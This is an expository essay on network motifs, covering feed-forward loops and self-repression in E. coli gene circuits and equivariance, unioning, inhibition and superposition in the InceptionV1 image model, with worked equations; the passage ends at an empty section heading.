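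*Analysis of feedforward loops* reproduces time courses in which the lac reporter reached ten per cent of its full level after about 13 minutes, and the araBAD reporter after about 26. When cAMP dropped, both fell to half their starting level in about 33 minutes. The arabinose system is therefore slower only at switching on, as the model predicts, so araBAD should not respond to a sufficiently short burst of cAMP.

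The comparison uses two different promoters, so something other than the loop could contribute to the difference. The delay is also shorter than the 30 minutes in the worked example, but the model predicts a shorter delay when some Y is already present at the start. *Structurally robust biological networks* reports that cells make a significant amount of AraC even when Crp is inactive. If Y started at 30 per cent of its steady level in the worked example, the delay would fall from 30 minutes to about 15.

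*A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression* (Kalir, Mangan and Alon, 2005) reports an experiment with a closer control. *E. coli* swims with flagella, long filaments that a motor in the cell wall turns. The regulator FlhDC activates a second regulator, FliA, and both activate the genes for the motor. Their effects add together, so either regulator is enough to keep the genes on, much as in an OR gate. The experimenters engineered cells so that they could switch FlhDC on and off from outside, and compared normal cells with mutants that lacked FliA.

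The reproduced time courses fit the prediction well. After FlhDC came on, the reporter reached half its final level at about 88 minutes in both kinds of cell. At 77 minutes after FlhDC went off, normal cells still had 90 per cent of the starting level, compared with 62 per cent in the mutants. Kalir and colleagues noted that the extra production time is of the same order as the time needed to assemble a flagellum. They suggested that the loop protects assembly from brief losses of signal, which a bacterium might encounter as it swims from place to place.

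### The incoherent loop as an accelerator

In their 2002 map of *E. coli*, Shen-Orr and colleagues found only six incoherent feed-forward loops. The map soon grew, and in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006) counted 138 feed-forward loops. About a third were of one incoherent type, in which A activates B and C, and B represses C.

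Suppose a signal activates A. C's protein, with concentration Z, starts to accumulate at the full rate. When B's protein reaches K, it cuts the production of C's protein by a factor F, the ratio of unrepressed to repressed output. If Z_st is the final, repressed level, then until the repression begins Z is heading for F times that level:

Z(t) = F · Z_st (1 − e^(−αt))

It reaches half of Z_st when the bracket equals 1/(2F), at the time

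T_half = (1/α) ln[2F/(2F − 1)]

With F = 10 and a half-life of 30 minutes, Z reaches Z_st/2 in about 2 minutes. Without repression, F = 1 and the time is the usual 30 minutes. This compares two circuits with the same final level. A strong promoter with no repressor would also bring Z to Z_st/2 in 2 minutes, but Z would then keep rising to ten times Z_st.

Whether Z overshoots its final level, Z_st, depends on when the repression begins. Suppose B's protein has the same half-life and K is half of Y_st. The repression then begins after 30 minutes, when Z is already five times its final level, and half an hour later Z is still three times that level. If F is very large, Z falls almost to zero and the response is a pulse. But if K is a tenth of Y_st, the repression begins after 4.6 minutes, just as Z reaches Z_st, and there is no overshoot. In this model the overshoot disappears whenever K/Y_st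 = 1/F. The same wiring can therefore produce either a pulse or a quick rise without overshoot, depending on F and K/Y_st.

Mangan and colleagues looked for the faster response in the genes that *E. coli* uses to feed on galactose. Crp activates these genes, which the group called galE, and also activates GalS, which represses them. The group grew cells on a little glucose and plenty of mannose, another sugar, so that Crp became active when the glucose ran out. They took readings every three minutes and found that galE reached half its steady level in 0.34 ± 0.04 cell generations, then overshot the steady level. The lac genes took more than one generation to reach half their steady level, as did galE when the group added fucose, a sugar that releases GalS from the DNA. When the group deleted the GalS binding site near galE, the response took about one generation.

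Deleting the site is a better control than comparing two different systems, but it doesn't isolate the loop completely, because a second repressor, GalR, uses the same site. Steady galE activity also rose only slightly, from 0.4 units with glucose to 0.5 with mannose alone, with an error of about 0.1, and the published curves show this rise on a normalised scale. The overshoot supports the model, since GalR is not under Crp's control and steady repression alone would not produce an overshoot. Mangan and colleagues also cite an artificial incoherent loop that Weiss and colleagues had built in *E. coli*, which produced the predicted pulse.

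### A gene that represses itself

A transcription factor that represses its own gene can respond faster too. Rosenfeld, Elowitz and Alon (2002) report in *Negative Autoregulation Speeds the Response Times of Transcription Networks* that more than 40 per cent of the known transcription factors in *E. coli* repress their own transcription.

In their model, the production rate is β/(1 + Y/K), where K is the concentration at which the protein halves its own production. If the repression is strong, Y is well above K for most of the rise, and the rate is approximately βK/Y:

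dY/dt = βK/Y − αY

Multiplying both sides by 2Y turns this into an equation for Y²:

d(Y²)/dt = 2βK − 2αY²

This is the original production equation with Y² in place of Y and twice the loss rate, so

Y(t) = Y_st √(1 − e^(−2αt))

Y reaches half of Y_st after ln(4/3)/(2α), or 0.21 cell generations for a stable protein. As long as the repression is strong, β and K affect the final level but not how long Y takes to reach half of it.

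Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this with a gene for the repressor TetR, fused to a fluorescent protein, under a promoter that TetR represses. To measure the rise from almost no active repressor, they added aTc, a chemical that binds TetR very tightly and inactivates it. The growing cells made TetR until it had bound all the aTc, and any further TetR was free to repress the gene. From that point, active repressor reached half its final level in about 0.2 cell generations, compared with a full generation for a gene without self-repression. The self-repressing gene also took a full generation when there was enough aTc to keep all the TetR inactive.

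This is a strong test because the last comparison uses the same circuit with the feedback working or disabled, and the limiting formula has no parameters to adjust. After the first 0.2 generations, however, the measured level rose faster than the formula predicts. Self-repression does not speed up switching off, because once production has stopped, only dilution or breakdown can remove the protein.

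### Does the wiring determine the function?

The arabinose and flagella loops have the same arrows with the same signs, but the first delays switching on and the second delays switching off, because C's promoter combines A and B differently in each. The graph does not show how the promoter combines them, so someone who had only the graph could predict a delay but not whether it would occur when switching on or when switching off. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon could predict more because biologists already knew a good deal about the arabinose promoter.

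Ingram and colleagues raised the same objection about the bi-fan, where changing the promoter rule turned an AND gate into an OR gate. They also simulated two hour-long inputs, arriving either together or one after the other. The size, steepness and timing of the outputs varied with the signs of the interactions, the promoter rule and the reaction rates. They concluded that a motif gives little insight into function without kinetic measurements, which were hard to obtain for whole networks. A mathematical model doesn't answer this objection, because someone still has to supply its K and F.

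The effective value of K may even change from hour to hour. Many transcription factors switch between active and inactive forms when a small molecule binds them, and only the active form counts. Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, write the effective binding constant as

K_eff = K_d / p_act(c)

where K_d is the fixed binding constant, c is the concentration of the small molecule, and p_act is the fraction of the factor that is active. The same loop could therefore produce different delays under different conditions. But the range has limits. In one of their examples, changing c can vary K_eff only about a thousandfold, so a behaviour that looks possible when a modeller chooses K freely may be impossible for the cell.

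A single loop can also have more than one use. *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* (2008) covers the galactose system again, but focuses on how output depends on input strength. A weak signal barely activates C, while a strong one also produces a lot of repressor, so C can be most active at an intermediate strength.

Payne and Wagner's enumeration of on-off circuits, in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, extends the objection to every three-gene wiring pattern. Ahnert and Fink replied with their broader notion of function, which they measured partly by how many separate outcomes a circuit can have. Three on-off genes have eight possible states, and each state leads eventually to a fixed state or a repeating cycle. The states that lead to the same outcome form a basin. If basin i contains a fraction s_i of the states,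 the basin entropy is

S = −Σ s_i ln s_i

It is zero if every starting state leads to the same outcome, and larger if there are several basins of similar size.

A feed-forward loop has 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 possible sets of rules, because gene A has no inputs, B has one and C has two. Under each set, the circuit reaches a single fixed state regardless of where it starts. A is constant after one step, B after two and C after three. A three-gene feedback loop has 64 possible sets of rules. Depending on the rules, it can settle into a fixed state or repeat every two, three or six steps.

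So the wiring does rule out some behaviors, such as oscillation. But predicting that a loop will not oscillate is much weaker than predicting that it will ignore a ten-minute signal. The same argument applies to any circuit without a feedback path, and it doesn't distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate.

Ahnert and Fink also compared basin entropy with how common the 13 connected three-node patterns are in four real networks, including the worm's nervous system and a mammalian signalling network. Patterns with feedback tended to be rarer. From one pattern to the next in the list, changes in entropy and changes in abundance had a correlation of −0.79 (p-value about 10⁻¹¹). That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the four networks belong to the same superfamily and so have similar profiles, which means they are not four independent tests.

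### From a function back to its wiring

A wiring pattern can have many functions and still be one of very few that can perform a particular function, such as adaptation. A circuit adapts if its output responds to a change in the signal and then returns to its previous level, even though the signal stays at its new value.

For small changes, we can work out which three-node circuits can adapt. Suppose the signal acts on A, and C is the output. Let g_AB be the change in B's rate of production for each unit change in A, with g_AC and g_BC defined similarly, and let α_B be B's loss rate. If A rises by a small amount δA, B eventually changes by δA · g_AB/α_B. C returns to its old level only if the direct and indirect effects cancel:

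g_AC + g_AB · g_BC/α_B = 0

Multiplying by α_B gives

g_AB · g_BC + α_B · g_AC = 0

This second form of the condition also holds when there are arrows from C back to A or B, as long as α_B includes any effect of B on its own production. There are two ways to satisfy the condition without cutting C off from the signal.

If neither term is zero and α_B is positive, the two paths from A to C must have opposite signs, which makes the circuit an incoherent feed-forward loop. If both terms are zero, α_B must be zero, so B adds up its inputs over time instead of tending to return to a particular level. Such a B can settle only as part of a negative feedback loop, an arrangement engineers call integral feedback. For example, if B rises whenever Z is above a target and falls whenever Z is below it, B can stop changing only when Z is at the target, whatever the signal.

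An adapting three-node circuit needs one of these designs, though it can also have other connections. Litovco, Barger and colleagues (2021) note in *Topologies of synthetic gene circuit for optimal fold change activation* that experimenters have built both designs into *E. coli* to achieve robust adaptation.

The wiring is necessary here but not sufficient, because most incoherent loops would not balance exactly. To adapt across a range of signals, a loop needs a mechanism that maintains the balance. For example, B can accumulate in proportion to A while C is produced in proportion to A divided by Y. Doubling A then eventually doubles Y as well, and C's production returns to its original rate. Dividing by Y is a good approximation of repression when Y is far above K.

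A circuit's structure therefore only partly determines its function. An incoherent loop doesn't necessarily adapt, but a biologist who has measured adaptation in a three-gene circuit can narrow the search to incoherent loops and integral feedback. The on-off models could not have shown this, because adaptation depends on quantities that cancel.

### What changes when motifs are joined

The models so far assume that nothing else acts on a loop's genes, which is rarely true. In *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018) measured how often feed-forward loops share nodes. In every network they studied, the loops overlapped more than in random networks with the same number of loops.

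Two loops can overlap in 12 ways, but two of these made up 80 to 90 per cent of the overlaps in the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast. In one, a single regulator is at the top of two otherwise separate loops, as Crp is at the top of loops for many kinds of food. In the other, the loops share both A and B and differ only in C. Sharing A and B need not change how either loop behaves, since the extra target does not act back on them. The single-loop equations could still apply to each C, with its own K, which could make the targets switch on at different times.

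Other ways of joining motifs do change their behaviour. Adler and Medzhitov (2022), in *Emergence of dynamic properties in network hypermotifs*, call these larger patterns hypermotifs. They distinguish motifs that share nodes from motifs connected by arrows. To find common combinations, they measured how often the same gene had two given roles, such as being the middle gene of a feed-forward loop and regulating itself. They compared this overlap with the overlap in 100 shuffled networks that had the same counts of every three-node pattern. In *E. coli*, the middle gene of a feed-forward loop regulated itself more often than expected from the shuffled networks.

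They then simulated the combination in an incoherent loop, assuming that B activates its own production. The circuit's response depends on the starting level of A. If A starts high, B switches itself on and C produces a pulse, as usual. If A starts low, B falls to zero and no longer represses C, which rises slowly to a high level and stays there. Self-activation of A or C did not produce this high state.

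This explanation depends on the sign of the self-regulation, so it may not apply to many real loops. AraC and GalS, the middle genes in the arabinose and galactose loops, repress themselves. According to Adler and Medzhitov, self-repression can speed up a combined circuit but cannot give it two stable states. A pattern that records only the presence of a self-arrow does not show whether the gene activates or represses itself. Similarly, a feed-forward loop drawn without a promoter rule does not show whether the delay comes at the start or the end.

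Joining motifs can remove the limit that Ahnert and Fink found. A feed-forward loop can't oscillate by itself, but Adler and Medzhitov simulated a pair in which one loop activates the other and is repressed by it, and the pair oscillated. The connections between the loops create a negative feedback path that neither loop contains. Knowing which motifs a network contains and how each one behaves is therefore not enough to determine the network's behaviour.

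The three natural systems in *E. coli* are some evidence that this problem is manageable. The flagella loop worked as predicted despite at least two additional feedback loops, and so did the galactose loop, despite a second repressor and several feedback effects on the sugar. But Alon's group chose well-studied systems in which they already knew the signs of the arrows, so we cannot infer from these three successes how often an unfamiliar loop would behave like a model of it in isolation.

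### A feed-forward loop in a neural network

*Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* attributes the loop's essential behaviours to the difference in delay between its two paths and the logic C uses to combine them. A neural network's wiring does not determine either of these.

An image classifier processes an image in one forward pass, computing each layer once from the layers before it. A feature does not accumulate or decay, so there is no α. The network computes C only after it has the final values of A and B. A therefore never affects C before B does, so a coherent loop cannot delay anything and an incoherent one cannot produce a pulse. Recurrent networks are more like cells in this way because they carry activity from one time step to the next. A language model runs a new pass for each piece of text it writes, and later passes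 can use information from earlier ones, but nothing makes a feature fade at a fixed rate between them.

Feed-forward loops do occur in attribution graphs of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later ones on a single prompt. If the graph is linearised, meaning that every effect is proportional to its cause, the total effect of A on C is the sum over the two paths:

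w_AC + w_AB · w_BC

where w_AC is the weight of the arrow from A to C, and so on. With w_AC = 0.5, w_AB = 0.8 and w_BC = 0.5, the total is 0.9. If B inhibits C instead, so that w_BC is −0.5, the total is 0.1. For the effect of A on C, a single arrow with the combined weight would do as well as the whole loop.

The condition for adaptation had the same form. Exact cancellation in a gene circuit still leaves a temporary response because the direct path acts first, whereas in a forward pass both contributions arrive together, so exact cancellation leaves no response.

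The AND gate does not follow from the wiring either. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and C is a neuron that adds them, subtracts a fixed number, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If the fixed number is 1.5, C is active only when both inputs are, as in an AND gate. If it is 0.5, either input is enough, as in an OR gate. The weights are the same in both cases. On a prompt where A and B are both active, a linearised graph would also be the same, because C's output then changes one for one with each input.

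A loop with an AND gate could still be useful in a neural network. If B becomes active only when A is strong, C will not respond to a weak A, roughly as the arabinose genes should not respond to a brief signal. But a single neuron with a suitable threshold could do the same without a loop. More often, B will also depend on other features, and the loop then makes A's effect on C depend on those features too. A researcher has to change the inputs to find out whether this is happening. In the example with both features active, silencing B turns C off completely if the fixed number is 1.5, but leaves C partly active if it is 0.5.

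## Patterns read from the weights of image models

To work out what a gene circuit does, a biologist has to measure how strongly its parts act on each other. In a neural network those strengths are the weights, and anyone who has the model can look them up. The difficulty is knowing what the connected neurons represent. *Zoom In* and related OpenAI papers, published in *Distill* in 2020 and 2021, address this problem in InceptionV1.

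### How to read a weight

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights, such as those of a curve detector, at every position in an image. A connection between two features in neighbouring layers is therefore a small grid of weights, often five by five, with one weight for each position of the earlier feature relative to the later one.

The grid of weights means little until you know what both features respond to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, which requires naming the values in the registers. The researchers usually labelled a neuron with an image, made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels so that the neuron fired more strongly. Whatever appeared in the final image was therefore something that caused the neuron to fire. They also looked at the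 photographs that activated the neuron most.

A researcher can then pick a later feature, find the earlier features with the largest weights to it, and look at the grids of weights connecting them. Between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with zeros and small negative weights around them. The later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer curve.

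This leaves out a long tail of small weights, and Voss and colleagues did not know how much these weights mattered. The work is also slow. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the model's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage of the early layers.

### Equivariance

The best-studied family consists of ten neurons in layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own preferred orientation. In the equation f(g·x) = g·f(x), f(x) is the list of their ten activities. If the detectors' orientations were evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36 degrees would shift every number in the list by one place, with the last moving to the first place.

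Olah and colleagues found families for several other transformations:

| Transformation | Example | Where the copies occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, lines and edges | Mostly early layers |
| Scale | Circles | Usually different layers, with small circles earlier |
| Hue | One hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Reflection | Dog snouts facing left and right | Middle layers |

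The families differ in how far a detector must be rotated before it matches itself again. A curve detector matches itself after 360 degrees, a line detector after 180, and a detector for crosshatched texture after 90. Some detectors vary in both orientation and hue. A colour contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so shifting both hues halfway round the colour wheel has the same effect as rotating the detector 180 degrees.

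Other cases fit the definition loosely. InceptionV1 has versions of the same dog-head feature for short and long snouts, but no simple operation on an image turns one kind of dog into the other. Olah and colleagues counted such cases as essentially the same phenomenon. That seems reasonable as a description, but defining the transformation more loosely makes it easier to find two features that it relates.

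The practical value of equivariance is that it reduces how many weights a person has to understand. Suppose four early curve detectors, for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, feed four later ones. That makes 16 connections. If each weight depends only on the difference between the two orientations, there are just four different numbers:

| | Later 0° | Later 90° | Later 180° | Later 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
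| Early 0° | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
| Early 90° | w₃ | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ |
| Early 180° | w₂ | w₃ | w₀ | w₁ |
| Early 270° | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₀ |

With n detectors in each layer, n numbers are enough to specify all n² entries in the weight matrix. In the real network, each entry is a grid that rotates with the detectors.

In InceptionV1, w₀ is positive and w₂ is negative, so each early curve detector excites the later detector for the same orientation and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation. Suppose w₀ = 1, w₂ = −1 and the other two weights are zero, and a cluttered image gives the early 0° detector an activity of 1 and the early 180° detector 0.4. The later 0° detector receives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The later 180° detector receives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so its output is zero, and the second layer has removed the weaker of the two conflicting readings.

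Symmetric weights also pass equivariance on from one layer to the next. Number the orientations 0 to 3, let f_a be the activity of early detector a and h_b that of later detector b, and write ReLU for the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

h_b(x) = ReLU(Σ_a w_(b−a) f_a(x))

Turning the image by 90 degrees moves the early activities along by one, so f_a(g·x) = f_(a−1)(x). Substituting this gives

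h_b(g·x) = ReLU(Σ_a w_(b−a) f_(a−1)(x)) = h_(b−1)(x)

The later activities also shift by one place, provided that any constant the neurons add to their inputs is the same for the whole family. Olah and colleagues therefore treated the symmetry of the weights as more fundamental and the rotated features as its consequence.

### Three kinds of equivariant circuit

In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, a family of rotated features is built from inputs that don't depend on orientation. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied fifteen neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, as when an object in focus stands in front of a blurred background. They wanted to know whether these neurons got their orientation from earlier oriented features.

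High-low frequency detectors, which respond where high-frequency texture meets low-frequency texture, are mostly not built from earlier neurons that already compare the two. Schubert and colleagues broke the incoming weights down into a few components and found the same two for every detector they analysed, one a mixture of neurons for high-frequency textures and the other a mixture for low-frequency textures. On synthetic patterns, both components responded to frequency and largely ignored orientation. The high-frequency component excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the low-frequency component does the reverse. Rotating that arrangement gives the next detector in the family. There are exceptions, such as an earlier neuron that already compares textures and still contributes.

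In one equivariant-to-invariant circuit, several detectors for a boundary between green and purple, each at a different orientation, feed one neuron that responds to green surrounded by purple, however the image is rotated. Olah and colleagues note that the weights follow the same pattern as in the high-low circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped. Curve detectors combine into circle detectors in a similar way at more than one scale, with detectors for larger curves feeding detectors for larger circles.

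The four-by-four table above is an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, in which the input and output features both rotate. The same circuit can be of different kinds for different transformations. For example, line detectors in InceptionV1 receive input from colour contrast detectors. A change of colour across the line excites them and a change along it inhibits them, whatever the two colours are. The line detectors therefore preserve orientation but not hue.

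### Unioning over cases

Many of the categories that InceptionV1 learned to tell apart are dog breeds, so it has many neurons that detect parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit through four layers in which one pathway detects dog heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, then merge in neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

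The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately, which tests the arrangement of the parts before the two cases are merged. A head facing left has its snout on the left and its neck on the right. A neuron that simply added up evidence for snouts and necks anywhere would respond to that head, but also to a snout and a neck on the same side. Because of their weights, the units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side.

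A small model shows what the mutual inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a head facing left and right:

L = ReLU(l − r), R = ReLU(r − l), U = L + R

| l | r | L | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

U responds to either input alone but not to both, which is the logical function XOR. Olah and colleagues say the dog-head circuit has some XOR-like properties in this sense. How closely it resembles XOR depends on the strength of the inhibition. If each pathway subtracts only half of the other's evidence, then L and R are each 0.5 when both inputs are 1, so U is 1 and the circuit behaves like OR.

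The same arithmetic appears in the second layer of InceptionV1. The first layer consists largely of Gabor filters, each of which responds to an edge at one orientation with a particular side lighter. These filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons that add the two members of such a pair, along with filters at similar orientations, and so respond to an edge whichever side is lighter. The paper calls this an early example of unioning over cases. If l and r are the brightness of the two sides, U in the model above is such a neuron. As an edge detector should, it does not respond to a patch where both sides are equally bright.

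The model also shows how reading weights can go wrong. Researchers often multiply the weights of several layers together, ignoring the ReLUs, to see how features in distant layers connect. In the model this gives (l − r) + (r − l) = 0, as if neither input had any effect on U. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in real boundary detectors, which accept fine texture on either side of a boundary. In the multiplied weights, high-frequency neurons two layers back appeared to have no influence on the detectors, but those neurons excited the detectors in one case and inhibited them in the other.

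Unioning and equivariance overlap, so a researcher could not count them independently. The dog-head circuit, which is a union, also appears in the article on equivariance as an equivariant-to-invariant circuit. But not every equivariant-to-invariant circuit is a union. A circle detector needs curves at many orientations at once, each in its proper place, while the dog-head neuron needs only one of its two cases. Both add up a family of transformed features, so the symmetry of the weights does not show which computation the circuit performs, just as the arrows of a feed-forward loop do not show which computation the loop performs.

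Olah reports in a talk that when the team removed the dog-head circuit's detector for a head and neck facing right, the model misclassified animals that faced right. This is better evidence than the weights alone that the two pathways have separate functions.

### Inhibition

Negative weights do several things in these circuits. Between opposite curves, they settle a conflict. Between neighbouring hues, they make a feature more specific.

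Suppose an early colour feature has an activity of 1 for its own hue, 0.6 for a hue 30 degrees away on the colour wheel, and 0.1 for one 60 degrees away. A later feature takes the activity of the early feature for the same hue and subtracts half the activity of each of the two early features 30 degrees away. For its own hue it gets 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. For a hue 30 degrees away it gets 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05. The response to a hue 30 degrees away therefore falls from 60 per cent of the peak in the early feature to about 12 per cent in the later one.

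In early layers, very different hues inhibit each other. Later layers already distinguish those hues, and inhibition there comes mainly from similar hues.

A neuron can even rely mainly on inhibition. One neuron in the layer before mixed3b detects the absence of colour, and almost all its large weights are negative. The early-vision overview describes it as roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). Elsewhere, inhibition from high-low frequency detectors helps later neurons recognise a continuous object, because a sharp change in texture would suggest a boundary.

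A rule about which features inhibit which, such as opposites inhibiting each other throughout a family, is informative in a way that merely finding inhibition is not, since trained networks have many negative weights. The rule could prove false when checked against members of the family that nobody has examined yet.

### Superposition

*Zoom In* names superposition as its third motif. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars from windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than having a neuron dedicated to cars. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

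Superposition seems to be a different kind of pattern from equivariance and unioning. It is a relation between features and neurons, while the other two are relations among features and can be described without knowing which neurons carry them. If you redraw the graph with features as its nodes, the rotated curves and the merged dog heads are still there, but you can no longer see the car feature spread across neurons.

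Storing more features than a layer has neurons leaves traces in the weights. Suppose a layer stores three features in two neurons, as directions 120 degrees apart, and a later layer reads each feature back along its own direction. The weight from each feature to its later copy is 1, but since cos 120° = −0.5, each feature also has a weight of −0.5 to the later copies of the other two. Someone reading these weights could conclude that this inhibition serves a purpose, when it is only a by-product of storing three features in two neurons.

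Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such by-products interference weights and suggest that they may be the main obstacle to reading whole models from their weights. A later note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, reports them in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the text fragment "IN" was to the output "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. At every size, some weights helped the model and others harmed it.

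This makes looking at the largest weights less reliable than it seemed in 2020. Other evidence supports the curve and dog-head circuits, but a researcher who finds an unfamiliar pattern of inhibition now has to check whether removing those weights makes the model worse.

Work on reading weights has continued despite this. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a way to extract circuits of concepts from vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image. The researchers train a second network to re-express the model's computation in sparse features, then read the weights between those features. These weights are the same for every input.

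### Tests of the curve family

Researchers have studied the curve detectors more closely than any other part of the model. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) rotated photographs that activated one detector. As that detector's activity faded, the detector for the next orientation became active, which is what equivariance predicts. They also drew artificial curves, the best of which raised a detector's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference.

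Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the detectors had responded. Strong responses corresponded closely to images with a curve at the right orientation. With images weighted by activity, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the neuron's output. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, because many of the other images contained faint curves. They found those curves by visualising which earlier features had made the neuron fire, so this part of the check depends on the network itself.

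The tests also showed that tiny changes in orientation or curvature could move a detector's activity by several standard deviations. The detectors follow a curve's orientation on average, but not smoothly.

A more demanding test is to build the circuit from its description. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a small program to set the weights of an artificial network with hundreds of neurons across five layers. Edge filters feed line detectors and small curve detectors, which feed larger curve detectors, with rotated copies of each type at every stage. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded much like those in the trained model.

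According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, one of the researchers set these roughly 50,000 weights without looking at the original network. Shah estimates that equivariance cut the amount to understand by a factor of about fifty. This is good evidence that the motif carries over between cases, since someone who understood one member of a family could write down the rest. But the artificial detectors did not handle varied colours and textures as the natural ones do. The description therefore covers how the network finds the shape of a curve, but leaves out much of how it does so in photographs.

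Olah and colleagues also trained a model on the same photographs with equivariance built in. They forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They did not tune the model, and its accuracy was "abysmal", but the layer corresponding to mixed3b still contained families like those in InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, boundaries, sharp bumps and parting fur.

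The researchers regarded this as a successful prediction. The result shows that when the architecture supplies the rotated copies, training produces many of the same templates as in InceptionV1. That would be surprising if the families in InceptionV1 were only a product of how people sorted them. The result can't show that networks tend to form rotated copies on their own, because this network's architecture required them. Its main limitation is that the people who sorted the families also judged which features counted as analogous.

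### Chosen examples and missing members

Olah and colleagues say they chose the four curve detectors with the cleanest weights and most even spacing, to make the circuit as simple as possible to teach, and that they chose the colour features in the same way. Other colour features respond to a range of hues and have more complicated connections. The team called the families in its early-vision overview "ad-hoc" and suspected that some were real while others were only convenient. Readers of the online version could click on any neuron to see its strongest connections, which is some protection against selective reporting but does not show what share of the model's circuits have this symmetry.

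The symmetry is also approximate. One member of a family may have slightly different wiring or respond to something extra, and a researcher who assumes that all the copies are alike will miss these differences. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because you can rotate a square grid of weights exactly by 90 degrees but not by 36. Some families also have gaps in the orientations they cover. In mixed3b, the preferred orientations of the curve detectors have two wide gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues thought that another kind of neuron, which responds to curves at two quite different orientations, helped to fill these gaps.

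A gap in the orientations covered by the known curve neurons could mean that the network handles those orientations differently, or that it spreads the missing detectors over several neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested the second possibility with sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features represented by combinations of neurons. Some of the features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

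Gorton also examined one of the double curve neurons, which the autoencoder split mainly into two single curve detectors and a weaker double one. When Gorton trained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on activity, the double feature shrank and the single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was partly a product of the method. Gorton offers these as examples, not a systematic survey. They still support the original claim, because researchers had predicted from equivariance that something should be in the gaps before anyone had a tool to find it.

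A second study, Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), automated the search for families. Its method is trained to predict the network's responses to 32 versions of an image (16 rotations, each with and without a flip) from the response to the original. Each feature it learns has 32 blocks, one per version, so rotating a feature means reordering its blocks. Two features belong to the same family if some reordering makes them nearly the same.

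The resulting clusters largely matched the families that the OpenAI team had sorted by hand. The blocks also showed each feature's symmetry, confirming that a curve matches itself only after a full turn and a line after a half turn. This is closer to a measurement than the 2020 work was. However, Gorton judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps, and a method that compares features under rotation is likely to find rotated features.

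### From ten detectors to one curve

A sparse autoencoder might also produce more curve detectors than the network has, because it is trained to reconstruct the network's activity rather than to find the right features. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a test on artificial data in which the true features were known and differed only in orientation. As more features shared the same space, autoencoders with the symmetry built in recovered them better than ordinary ones did, despite reconstructing the data less accurately. The researchers suspected that the ordinary ones were learning features that matched none of the true ones but helped to reconstruct the data.

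Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that it is a mistake to expect one direction for each feature. Their method groups directions into blocks and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. The active blocks indicate what is present, and the position within a block indicates which version of it. They tested the method on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Its three variants recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder broke the shapes into pieces and recovered about 53 per cent.

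In InceptionV1, the method found a single continuous family of curve representations that all the known curve neurons read from. If this is right, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features are samples from one continuum. How many curve detectors the layer contains, and which are missing, then depends largely on how finely someone divides that continuum.

Equivariance does not depend on the division into ten detectors. Suppose two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, represent the orientation θ of a curve. Turning the image by an angle φ rotates this pair by φ, to cos(θ + φ) and sin(θ + φ). The equation f(g·x) = g·f(x) still holds, but g now rotates a pair of numbers smoothly instead of moving ten activities along a list. Olah and colleagues had noted in 2020 that a network could be equivariant without having transformed copies of a neuron. In the two-number representation, the four weights in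 the table would become one function of the angle between two curves, and the division into ten detectors would reflect the neurons that the team happened to start from.

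## Patterns traced in language models

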